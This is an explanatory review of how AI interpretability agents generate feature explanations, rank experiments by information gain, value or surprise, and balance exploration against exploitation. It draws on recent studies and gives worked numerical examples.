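Instructions can push an agent towards explanations of this kind. SAGE tells its agent to make specific claims, such as "English -tion suffixes" rather than "English words", and to include at least one hypothesis about what should leave the feature inactive. The choice of negative examples also matters. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* selects negative sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, because these are better at exposing a false explanation. Under each of the last three explanations in the table, the feature would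 be inactive on a sentence about the weather, so testing that sentence couldn't help to choose between them.

### Are model-generated ideas too similar?

If a language model tends to produce the same few ideas, asking it for more explanations won't help much. The largest test of this comes from other sciences. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, took the central puzzle and background from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They removed text that revealed the original hypotheses and asked 26 language models to propose their own. Each participating author then received five model-generated hypotheses for their own paper and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true they were, and how willing they would be to pursue them. Of the 6,749 participants, 5,259 provided usable ratings.

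The 19 models that answered without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, tended to propose similar hypotheses. The seven reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, covered a wider range, and their diversity didn't differ significantly from the human authors'. Model size didn't fully explain the difference. The researchers measured diversity by converting each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, so the result doesn't depend on the scientists' ratings.

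A one-point higher probability rating was associated with a 0.31-point increase in the scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.12 points for novelty. The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. They rated only model-generated hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether people or models had more novel ideas.

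Language models acting as judges preferred the model-generated hypotheses to the authors' own. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the model-generated hypotheses 6.67 for novelty and the authors' 4.36. But no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality rated, so this preference is weak evidence of real novelty. The low correlations are also a reason for caution about InterpAgent's ranking, which relies heavily on a language model's judgements.

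The models also rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors proposed it, none of the models did.

The diversity results apply only partly to interpretability. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, the preprint site that hosts most computing research, and tested models older than today's best. They also let each model respond only once, without running experiments, whereas an interpretability agent gets new activations after every test and these can force it to abandon its first idea. The difference between the two groups is still a good reason to use a reasoning model to generate explanations, and giving separate agents different starting ideas may add more variety.

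For this purpose, however, variety is better measured by the number of possible tests for which two explanations predict different results than by how similar the explanations are in meaning. "Any contraction with 'n't'" and "the ending of 'can't'" are close in meaning, but only the first predicts that the feature will activate on "won't". Novelty also matters less, because an ordinary explanation that predicts a feature's activations is better than an original one that doesn't.

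The shortage of "no effect" hypotheses could be the more serious problem for interpretability. A feature may have no coherent meaning, or steering with it may change the output no more than steering in a random direction would. An agent that never considers these possibilities can keep producing explanations for noise. The survey didn't test interpretability agents for this omission, but a scaffold can easily guard against it by requiring every set of explanations to include the possibility that the feature has no coherent meaning or no effect.

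## Ranking the possible next experiments

An agent with several explanations can usually generate more tests than it can run. Most scaffolds don't score these tests. They give the model the results so far and prompt it for the next step, and it proposes something plausible. MAIA and SAGE both choose experiments this way. The choice may be good, but without a comparison nobody can tell whether another test would have been more informative.

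### Letting a model judge the options

One improvement on the default is to have a model compare several options before the agent continues. An early example comes from the AI Scientist, a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes machine-learning papers. In its first version, each experiment built on the one before, and its developers found the results short-sighted. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) replaced this sequence with a tree of experiments.

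Each node in the tree is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. The system marks a node as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that reads images finds a problem with the plots. In every round, it selects several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it selects a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it uses best-first search, in which a language model uses the working nodes' scores, training curves and plots to select the most promising one. The system then writes a new experiment that builds on that node.

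The tree grows in four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. The first stage allows 21 nodes and the others 12 each. After each stage, the judge selects one node as the starting point for the next.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. People had chosen the three ideas from about 40 and the best manuscript from several runs of each idea. The successful paper reported that its proposed training method didn't help. The team later found that about 57% of the paper's test data overlapped with its training data, which the judge had not caught.

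Best-first search has a weakness in interpretability because high scores and clean plots suggest that an experiment ran well but don't show whether it distinguished between two explanations. A judge that relies on them may rank a test that refutes the agent's preferred explanation below one that confirms it.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, use a judge before running the experiments. They found that language models were unreliable at forecasting an experiment's exact score, so their judge compares candidates in pairs. Their agent writes 15 versions of the next experiment and runs the winner of a knockout tournament among them.

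They tested this on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one processor for each. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the judge could run small trials before choosing. When the researchers instead ran every candidate and kept the best one, without counting the extra time, the average was 0.748. The judge with trials achieved about 70% of the gain available from better selection. The trials slowed the agent at first, but it matched the ordinary agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

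These tasks have a score to maximise, so the better candidate is the one that scores higher. An agent trying to explain part of a model needs another way to define a good experiment.

### How much a test is expected to teach

Expected information gain is the amount by which an experiment should reduce the agent's uncertainty, computed before the agent runs it. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956. It requires a probability for each explanation and a prediction of what each explanation implies for the test. Entropy, measured in bits, expresses the uncertainty:

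H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the explanations, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely explanations give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the test:

EIG(test) = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

In an invented example, an agent has found a direction in a model's activations that is active when the model refuses commands such as "Kill my neighbour". The direction may track harmful requests (probability 0.5), the word "kill" (0.3) or commands of any kind (0.2). The entropy of these probabilities is 1.49 bits. The table shows four possible tests.

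| Test | Harm (0.5) | The word "kill" (0.3) | Commands (0.2) | Chance that the direction is active | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful "kill" commands | Active | Active | Active | 1 | 0 bits |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Silent | Active | Silent | 0.3 | 0.88 bits |
| "Write a poem" | Silent | Silent | Active | 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| "Kill this process" | Silent | Active | Active | 0.5 | 1 bit |

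"Kill this process" is the best choice. There is a 50% chance that the direction will be inactive, which would leave harm as the only explanation and reduce the entropy to 0. There is a 50% chance that it will be active, which would rule out harm and leave the word "kill" with a probability of 0.6 and commands with 0.4, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. The expected entropy after the experiment is therefore 0.49 bits, down from 1.49, so the expected gain is 1 bit.

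Testing additional harmful "kill" commands would not help the agent distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict that the direction will be active. An agent without a rule for ranking experiments could easily run these tests anyway, since the commands resemble the examples that led it to the direction.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with the default of asking a model to choose. The comparison shows what a rule adds, whereas other researchers have studied how models explore without one. The questions were biological, such as whether a drug increases a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell. Each question had 16 related experiments with hidden results, and the researchers used each method to choose which result to reveal first.

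To apply the rule, the researchers trained a model called Ibis0 to give accurate probabilities and a second model to generate possible results. For each candidate experiment, the second model wrote one result that supported the hypothesis the experiment directly tested and one that didn't. Ibis0 estimated how likely the supportive result was and how each result would change its probabilities on the main question.

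The first experiment chosen by the rule reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 bits when a model named the experiment, a difference of about 2.5 times. Asking a model was still better than choosing at random, which reduced uncertainty by 0.023 bits.

That ratio probably overstates the rule's advantage, because the rule relied on Ibis0 to choose experiments and Igoe and colleagues also used a version of Ibis0 to measure every method's gain. When they instead compared how much probability the correct answer had after each method's experiments, the rule did only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5. In one of the three areas, gene responses to drugs, the best methods of both kinds were statistically tied on information gained.

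Ibis0 did no better than the other models when the researchers asked it to name an experiment. Its more accurate probabilities helped only when the system used them to compute a score for each option.

The rule can only rank tests that someone has thought of. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), an agent plays Twenty Questions, which has far too many possible questions to score. A language model writes up to 15 questions that should split the remaining animals roughly in half, and the rule is used to select from those. If the list in the invented example had contained only harmful "kill" commands, the best score would have been 0 bits. When all the scores are low, that is a reason to write different tests instead of just running the highest-ranked one.

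### What a test is worth to a decision

Expected information gain treats all uncertainty as equally important, but a safety team may care about only part of it. The more general approach in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* chooses experiments by their expected utility. When the purpose is to support a decision, a test's value is the improvement it should bring to that decision:

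Value(test) = Σ P(result) × (best expected payoff after that result) − (best expected payoff now) − cost

Suppose the team in the invented example wants to use the direction as a harm detector. If the team uses it, they gain 10 points if it tracks harm and lose 10 if it doesn't. If they don't use it, they get 0. When the probability that it tracks harm is 0.5, using it also has an expected value of 0.

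Testing the direction on "Kill this process" has a 50% chance of giving the team a good detector, worth 10 points, and a 50% chance of giving them a reason not to use it, worth 0. The test's expected value is therefore 5 points, before subtracting the resources needed to run it. Testing the Python question is worth 3 points, because even if the direction did not activate on it, the probability that the direction represents harm would rise only to 0.71, and the team might still adopt a bad detector. Testing "Write a poem" is worth 2 points, and testing more harmful "kill" commands is worth 0.

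So far the ranking is the same as before. But suppose the agent runs "Kill this process" and the direction is active, which rules out the explanation that it tracks harm. Testing whether it tracks the word "kill" or commands would still yield 0.97 bits, close to the maximum for a single yes-or-no result. The result would be worth nothing to the team, because the direction is a poor harm detector in either case. The agent should look for another direction instead, though a researcher who wants to know how models represent commands should run the test.

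The rule requires payoffs, which the agent can't find by experimenting on the model. Rough estimates are often enough, because the agent mostly needs to know which results would change what the team does. The 0.97-bit test has no value in this example whether the penalty for a false detector is 10 points or 100.

### How AutoDiscovery searches for surprise

An agent without a decision to inform, or even a question, needs another source of direction. Bayesian surprise measures how far a result moved the agent's beliefs:

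Surprise = Σ P(after) × log₂ [P(after) / P(before)]

In the invented example, if the direction is active on the Python question, the probability of the "kill" explanation rises from 0.3 to 1, a surprise of 1.74 bits. If the direction is inactive, the surprise is 0.51 bits. The average surprise, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.88 bits, the same as the expected information gain. These two averages are always equal if the agent's probabilities are right. In practice the two measures are used differently, because the agent can only compute surprise after it has seen a result. Surprise is useful for deciding which past lines of work to continue.

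Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, use it to explore datasets with no research question. For each hypothesis, their system goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes an experiment and predicts its outcome. In a dataset on hurricanes, it might predict that storms with higher wind speeds cause more property damage.
2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. If k answers are "true", the average belief is (1 + k) / 32.
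3. Other copies of the model write the code, run it, check the output and review whether the experiment followed the plan.
4. The system asks 30 more times, now with the result in the prompt, and adds these answers to the first 30. If m of the new answers are "true", the average belief becomes (1 + k + m) / 62.
5. The hypothesis counts as a surprise if the average has moved from one side of 0.5 to the other. The reward is 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise.

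For example, if 24 of the first 30 answers are "true", the average is 0.78. If only 3 of the next 30 are "true", the average falls to 0.45, and the system records a surprise.

The system combines the two sets of answers because new evidence tends to override the model's earlier belief. In one check, GPT-4o's average belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. Given 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the average fell to 0.51. Adding the counts from both sets of answers gave 0.74. This was only a partial correction, because equally strong facts on both sides should cancel out and leave the belief near 0.96.

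The original rule also has trouble detecting reversals of the firmest beliefs. If the first 30 answers are all "true", the average is still 0.52 even when 29 of the next 30 are "false". The system then records no surprise and gives no reward, though such a reversal could be the most important discovery in the dataset.

### Upper confidence bounds

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis builds on the results along one branch. Always following the branch with the most surprises could leave a better one unexplored. The system therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which scores each branch with an upper confidence bound:

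Score(h) = (surprises in h's branch) / N(h) + C × √(2 ln N(parent) / N(h))

N(h) is the number of visits to a branch, meaning hypothesis h and everything below it, and C sets how much the system explores. The first term is the branch's success rate so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the branch's share of the visits grows.

Suppose the system has visited a parent's two branches ten times. Eight visits to branch A produced four surprises, and two visits to branch B produced none. With the exploration constant C at 1, A scores 0.50 + 0.76 = 1.26 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52. The system visits B next, since two failures are weak evidence that the branch has no surprises. With C at 0, the search is greedy and stays with A.

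After selecting a branch, the system proposes a new hypothesis, tests it, and adds the reward to the record of every hypothesis above it. It also limits how many new hypotheses one parent can produce until that parent has had more visits.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the search on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than the other search methods and came first on 17 datasets. The advantage over greedy search disappeared when they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model. They suspect that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, so even a greedy search keeps finding something new. The choice of search rule may therefore matter less for an agent built on a current model than the GPT-4o results suggest.

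A model's surprise is only useful if it points to something people didn't already know. The researchers asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field to judge the hypotheses. When the search rewarded measured changes in the model's beliefs, 67% of the system's surprises also surprised these people. When it instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising if asked directly, the figure was 11%.

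However, people didn't find the results of the surprise-driven search more useful. Their average usefulness rating was between 0.78 and 0.80 whether the search rewarded surprise, interest or usefulness. A surprising result can be irrelevant to any decision, like the distinction between "kill" and commands in the detector example.

In February 2026, the team updated the system so that the model can also answer "maybe true" or "uncertain", or decline to answer. Researchers can give new evidence more weight than the model's first answers. The reward now grows with the size of the change in belief, so smaller changes still earn some reward. The original search produced wide, shallow trees, so the new version compares each hypothesis with its own follow-ups and continues from whichever scores highest. This leads to longer chains and more complex hypotheses.

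### Surprise should depend on what the agent has learned

AutoDiscovery measured the model's initial belief in each hypothesis without showing the model earlier discoveries, so a hypothesis that followed almost directly from a previous result could still count as a surprise. Similarly, an interpretability agent might learn that a feature is active on "can't" in news articles, then earn another reward for finding the same thing in novels.

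Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, first checked whether this happened. They showed experts in neuroscience and social science each new hypothesis beside the five most similar earlier ones and their results. The experts agreed that the earlier results were informative for 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

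The researchers then gave the model the 25 most similar earlier discoveries before asking for its first belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the old method had recorded about 85 surprises. With the added evidence, 53.5% of them disappeared and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, for a net drop of 37.5%. Showing the model every earlier discovery removed fewer surprises and, in longer runs, used more than eight times as many tokens.

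The obvious fix was to reward only surprises that survived this check. It made almost no difference to how many the search found. The reward affected which branch the system extended, but within the branch the system still picked at random from hypotheses it had already written. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how it made that choice:

- It discards a hypothesis if the earlier discoveries already move the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
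- It chooses the remaining hypothesis that least resembles those already tested.
- It removes duplicates before running them, where the original system only looked for duplicates at the end.

Together, these changes produced 30.6% more surprises by the stricter measure, about 41 extra in a run of 500 hypotheses. About half of the gain came from removing duplicates, which a scaffold could do without estimating any probabilities.

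The filter can discard a hypothesis that is worth retesting. Suppose an early experiment had a bug and wrongly showed that a feature has no effect. The model would then assign a higher probability to "no effect", and the filter could remove the experiment that would have exposed the error.

### Using past results and cheap trials

An agent can also use its own past results to decide which experiments are worth running, without computing information gain or surprise. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and runs a small trial when past results aren't enough.

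After each experiment, the system records what it tried, what happened and a short lesson. The lesson covers when the finding applies, what the evidence supports and what it implies for later choices. An interpretability agent might record, "On this model, steering at strength 20 makes the output incoherent, so keep later tests below that."

When the agent considers a new direction, the system retrieves the relevant lessons and a language model judges whether they are enough for a decision. The lessons may be insufficient if they come from different conditions, contradict each other or leave the main uncertainty unresolved. If so, the model identifies what is missing, and the agent designs a trial of at most 120 seconds to find out. After the trial, the agent runs the full experiment, revises the idea or rejects it. The trial becomes a new record even if the agent rejects the idea.

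This resembles the decision rule without the numbers. The system runs a trial only when the result could change what it does next.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 25 machine-learning research topics, and a language model graded the code, its execution and the analysis of results. The system averaged 0.674, compared with 0.596 for the best existing system and 0.419 for AI Scientist-v2, all running on the same model. Most of the improvement came from the analysis score, which measures whether the evidence supports the conclusions and rose from 0.442 to 0.582.

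Removing the store of past results lowered the overall score to 0.506, and removing the trials lowered it to 0.565. The written lessons mattered less, since the system still scored 0.649 with only the raw records. An agent that keeps good records may therefore get most of the benefit without a separate step to summarise them.

The evidence on efficiency is weaker. The system used 11.4% fewer tokens per topic than the best existing system, but Wei and colleagues didn't report the experiments' computing time, which they had set out to reduce. They also repeated the test on only one topic, where four runs scored between about 0.68 and 0.77. And the store starts empty for each topic, so nobody has yet shown that lessons from one investigation help with the next.

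### Where the rules go wrong

Every rule that uses probabilities depends on the agent assigning reasonable ones. Suppose the agent in the invented example had assigned probabilities of 0.1 to harm, 0.5 to "kill" and 0.4 to commands. The Python question would then have ranked first at 1 bit, and "Kill this process" would have dropped to 0.47 bits.

Current models often get these numbers wrong. Igoe and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three-quarters of the time, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. Both models' probabilities were generally too low and changed too much in response to individual results. An agent that overreacts in this way will overestimate how informative each test will be and may rule out an explanation after one result. Telling the models that half the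 hypotheses were true made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but their rankings worse.

A more serious problem arises when the list omits a plausible explanation. The direction in the example might track the model's decision to refuse. If so, it would not activate on "Kill this process", because the model would comply. If the agent finds no activation, it will become certain that the direction tracks harm, although refusal would explain the result just as well.

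A harmful "kill" command that the model obeys, perhaps because a researcher has prefilled its answer, would reveal the mistake. The harm, "kill" and command explanations all predict activity there, so the test's expected information gain is 0 bits. Only the missing explanation predicts no activity. The agent can't use expected information gain to find a test for an explanation it hasn't considered.

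*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026) describes a method that adds new explanations between experiments. A language model proposes types of equation that might describe an unknown system. A numerical program fits them to the data, calculates how well the evidence supports each one and selects the next experiment by expected information gain. It then shows the language model where the predictions are still wrong, so that the model can propose new types of equation. On four benchmarks, the method's final predictions were more accurate than those of agents that relied on a language model alone. Explanations of features are harder to fit to data than equations, but an agent can still look for results that none of its explanations predicted well.

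Noise makes tests less informative. If one reading in ten is wrong, the expected gain from "Kill this process" falls from 1 bit to 0.53. An agent that ignores the noise could permanently discard the right explanation because of one bad reading. It could also waste effort on a test whose result is hard to predict but uninformative, because it is random under every explanation.

Ranking experiments by surprise is especially vulnerable to errors, because a bug can produce a result that contradicts what the agent believed. In a sample of 175 AutoDiscovery implementations from one dataset, reviewers judged about 98% faithful to the plan. A search that rewards surprise could still favour the few that were wrong. An agent should repeat a surprising result before building on it.

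Looking only one step ahead can also mislead the agent. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the most informative next experiment may be a poor choice if a less informative one would make better experiments possible later. For example, checking that a steering tool works scores 0 bits because it gives the agent no information about harm, "kill" or commands, but if the tool is broken, every later steering test will be worthless.

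The rules also need to account for the resources each experiment takes. Igoe and colleagues assumed that these are the same for every experiment, but an interpretability agent may be choosing between a prompt that takes a second and an SAE that takes hours to train. Ranking takes resources too, since their method needs about 80 model calls to score 16 candidates. In the invented example, the agent could run all four tests in less time than those calls would take, so it wouldn't need to rank them. Ranking is easier to justify when a single experiment takes far more resources than the calls needed to score it.

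## Dividing effort between new options and the current one

Over an investigation, an agent has to divide a limited budget between the option that looks best so far and options it has barely tried. Suppose an agent is studying why a model flatters its users and finds that steering against one SAE feature slightly reduces the flattery. The agent could use its next 20 experiments to study that feature (exploitation) or to test others (exploration). It may never find a feature with a much larger effect if it only exploits, but it may end up with many weak leads and no explanation if it only explores.

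Researchers often study this trade-off with a multi-armed bandit, a game named after slot machines. In each round, a player chooses one of several options, each with a fixed average payoff that the player doesn't know, and sees only the result of that choice. Regret measures how much the player loses by choosing badly:

Regret = Σ (average payoff of the best option − average payoff of the chosen option)

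The sum runs over the rounds, and computing it requires knowing which option is best. Experimenters who set the payoffs themselves know this, but nobody does in the flattery investigation. If the agent stays with its first feature and reports a modest effect, a reader can't tell whether it missed a better option.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides an agent's shortfall from the best possible result into a part due to poor exploration and a part due to poor use of what it found. It does this by comparing both results with the best one achievable from the information the agent gathered. In an invented example, the best feature in a model would remove 80% of its flattery, the best one the agent tested would remove 50%, and the one it reports removes 40%. Poor exploration accounts for 30 of the 40 missing points and poor use of the results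 for 10. A reviewer could find the 10 points by reanalysing the agent's data, but would have to test the features the agent skipped to find the other 30.

### Locking onto an early favourite

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem in which they repeatedly chose among five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never returned to it. Extra rounds can't correct this mistake, because an agent learns nothing about a button it no longer presses. With some versions of the prompt, GPT-4 instead kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and never used what it had learned.

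Only one set-up avoided both failures. In it, the researchers gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, told it to reason step by step, and showed it each button's average result and number of presses instead of a list of past results. When they restored the list, the share of runs in which GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half rose from 3% to 12%.

Newer models are much better at reading such a list. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a finished record and asked only which button had performed best. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled, but GPT-5-mini was always right. The GPT-5 models still had trouble when the best action depended on a changing situation. In one such test, with situations described in words, GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression.

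An agent can read its results correctly and still fail to try the alternatives. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent passes simple arithmetic questions to one of two helpers for 50 rounds. Helper A answers correctly 60% of the time and helper B 50%. Before each choice, the agent sees how often it has asked each helper and how often that helper was right. The prompt also includes a warning that a helper with few attempts may be underexplored. The researchers ran the experiment 30 times with each of three models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

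All three models tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds and give it nearly every question. In many runs, that helper was B. The upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for options with few trials, mostly chose A but kept trying B. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but it also often ended up with a single helper.

Some of these wrong choices were unavoidable, since 50 rounds are too few to distinguish 60% from 50% reliably. They also did little harm, because using B every time gives only five fewer correct answers on average. Qwen failed more clearly when the researchers widened the gap. With A at 10% and B at 50%, it still often gave nearly all the questions to A, although a few more questions to B would probably have revealed the difference.

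JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found the same tendency in searches with many more options. In one task, a model has 48 chances to measure a hidden curve that has one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. A short program spreads 80% of its measurements across the whole range and takes the rest near the highest point found so far. On average it reached 97% of the maximum height, while GPT-5 reached 72%. In another task, some branches of a tree offer good rewards early and then stop improving, while others start badly but end much higher. GPT-5 scored 63% of the maximum and a simple program scored 96%. An interpretability agent could similarly keep working on an easy first result, such as a feature with a plausible label, that leads to nothing more.

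GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in these tests, so they understate what it can do. But more reasoning does not reliably help. GPT-5-mini's score on the curve fell from 77% to 58% when it reasoned for longer.

### When a little exploration is worse than none

An agent may also have to explore before it knows what it will need. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in three text-based worlds involving household chores, science experiments and crafting objects. Each agent had up to 100 steps to look around, with no task to complete. The researchers had listed the places, objects and possible actions a good explorer should discover, and scored each agent on the share it found.

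Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the items on average, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and Qwen3-4B found 28.5%. The weaker explorers often repeated themselves or stopped early. In the household world, Qwen3-4B stopped after an average of 19 steps, while Claude continued for 62.

The researchers then tested whether the discoveries were useful by giving each explorer's findings to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, for use in tasks in that world. Claude's notes raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's raised it by 2.0. Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2 points, so it would have done better to start on the task directly. In a separate test in the household world, notes from only ten steps of exploration also lowered success, even when a model trained to explore wrote them.

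Ye and colleagues think that incomplete notes act as noise. The losses were small, and a stronger model might have ignored bad notes. Still, an interpretability agent could make the same mistake if it briefly examined a few features, summarized "how the model works" and relied on that summary for the rest of the investigation. The summary should at least record what the agent didn't examine.

Training can make this problem worse. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. A model that has learned to finish known tasks quickly may therefore be a poor choice for exploring an unfamiliar one.

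### More tests without better tests

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a task that is closer to research than a bandit problem or free exploration of a household, because it requires more experimental design. An agent investigates a system of randomly named variables and must report which ones directly cause an outcome, and how strongly. It can buy observations of the system cheaply or pay more for experiments that set variables to chosen values. It decides what to buy, how many samples to take and when to submit an answer.

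The main difficulty is separating direct causes from indirect ones. If X changes Z and Z changes the outcome, then changing X will change the outcome too, even though X isn't a direct cause. A controlled experiment changes X while holding Z and the other variables fixed. The benchmark covers 6,727 runs with 13 models, with some runs on systems with linear effects and others on systems with nonlinear ones.

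Given more money, the agent mostly tested more variables. On linear systems, a budget 125 times larger raised the share of runs with exactly the right list of causes from 17% to 78%. Yet the agent ran no controlled experiments until it had the largest budget, and then in only 15% of runs. At the smallest budget, 90% of its errors concerned variables it had never tested, while at the largest, 81% concerned variables it had tested without holding the others fixed. On nonlinear systems, however, the larger budget raised the median number of controlled experiments from 4 to 14 per run.

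As the number of variables grew from 6 to 18, the number Claude Sonnet 4.6 left unresolved rose from 4.6 to 8.5, but its accuracy on those it resolved barely changed.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors on linear systems to how agents collected evidence, and only a few to how they interpreted it. But that figure counts only experiments as evidence. When the researchers also counted what a proper regression on the observations would have shown, they could attribute only 31.3% of the errors to missing or inadequate data. In most of the other cases, the agent had already collected the data it needed but hadn't analysed it. Most of the errors came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

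The effect of tools supports this second reading. Giving the agent four basic statistical tools at the smallest budget helped it more than increasing the budget 125-fold without them, because the tools let it use the observations that took up little of its budget. Tools for checking a proposed causal structure made no difference, since the agent usually had no sound proposal to check. Offering more tools could reduce the benefit. On nonlinear systems, a single curve-fitting tool reduced the median error from 0.094 to 0.076, but with all 16 tools the error was 0.102.

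On one set of 15 linear systems, two of six models ran about ten controlled experiments per run, while the other four ran at most one. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without special instructions and identified the causes correctly every time. Poor exploration is therefore not inherent to language models, and a result from GPT-4 or Qwen2.5-7B is weak evidence about an agent built on a current model.

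### Which remedies worked

The table shows the main remedies whose effects researchers measured directly. The measures differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable between rows.

| Remedy | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the upper-confidence-bound formula in the prompt | Choi and colleagues: runs in which Qwen ended up favouring the worse helper | 50% | 23.3% |
| Calculate the formula's scores for the agent | The same test | 50% | 0% |
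| Replace the history with a summary, six times per run | JafariRaviz and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B's share of the maximum on the hidden curve | 33% | 62% |
| Split the budget among four separate runs | The same study: GPT-5's share of the maximum on the tree | 63% | 94% |
| Add a reward for exploring to the training | Ye and colleagues: Qwen3-4B's task success after a period of exploration | 73.5% | 79.5% |
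| Limit how many samples one purchase can include | Liu and colleagues: runs with exactly the right causes | 21% | 64% |

Telling an agent to explore had mixed results. It can make the agent explore more without helping it judge when exploring is worthwhile. According to *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often commit early to a worse option if nobody tells them to explore. Choi and colleagues' prompt included a reminder to explore, but half of Qwen's runs still ended with the worse helper. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), the instruction "Make sure to explore" made models try more options, but it usually increased regret when their first choice had been right.

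Agents did better with a written procedure than with a description of the goal. When Liu and colleagues told agents working on nonlinear systems what the scoring rewarded and when to stop, the rate of controlled experiments rose only from 0.54 to 0.59, and accuracy didn't improve. When the prompt instead described a five-step strategy that included holding the other variables fixed, the rate rose to 0.97 and the median error fell by about a quarter.

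Following a procedure doesn't guarantee the right answer, though. On linear systems, three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to do so when the prompt described how, and they identified the causes correctly in 87%, 73% and 40% of runs. Liu and colleagues emphasise that all three fell short of GPT-6 Astra's 100%. But two of them did better than two other models that ran such experiments unprompted, which reached only 60% and 53%.

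The calculator results show that Qwen could follow the upper-confidence-bound scores once it had them, and that much of its remaining difficulty was in computing them. An agent that can write code could compute these scores itself.

The summaries probably helped partly because they were shorter than the full history, and partly because they listed the gaps between measured points and included a question about whether the model was stuck near a low peak. An interpretability agent's notes could include similar reminders, such as which layers it hasn't examined and which explanations it has tested only once.

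Splitting the budget into four shorter runs helps, which is odd because a single run could make all the same choices. The gain came from the four fresh starts, which gave the agent more chances to begin in a good place. GPT-5 improved greatly on the tree but only from 72% to 75% on the curve.

Training could have the broadest benefit because it can improve an agent's habits without a special prompt. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by alternating between rewarding completed tasks and rewarding discoveries. Its success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2% even when it began a task without exploring first. *EVOLvE* (2024) reports that small models trained on examples from good bandit algorithms could outperform larger models, though they didn't match the algorithms. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares this kind of imitation with reinforcement learning, which did equally well in familiar settings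 and better in new ones. The trained models still had subtle failures of exploration.

### How closely these tests resemble interpretability work

The biggest difference from open-ended interpretability work is that researchers gave these agents their options. Choi and colleagues' agent knew that there were two helpers, and Liu and colleagues' agents knew the name of every variable. In the flattery investigation, the cause could be a combination of features or something that the SAE didn't capture, so an agent could test every feature and still explore too little. Ye and colleagues' agents did have to discover what was in their worlds, but the researchers could score them only because they had a complete list.

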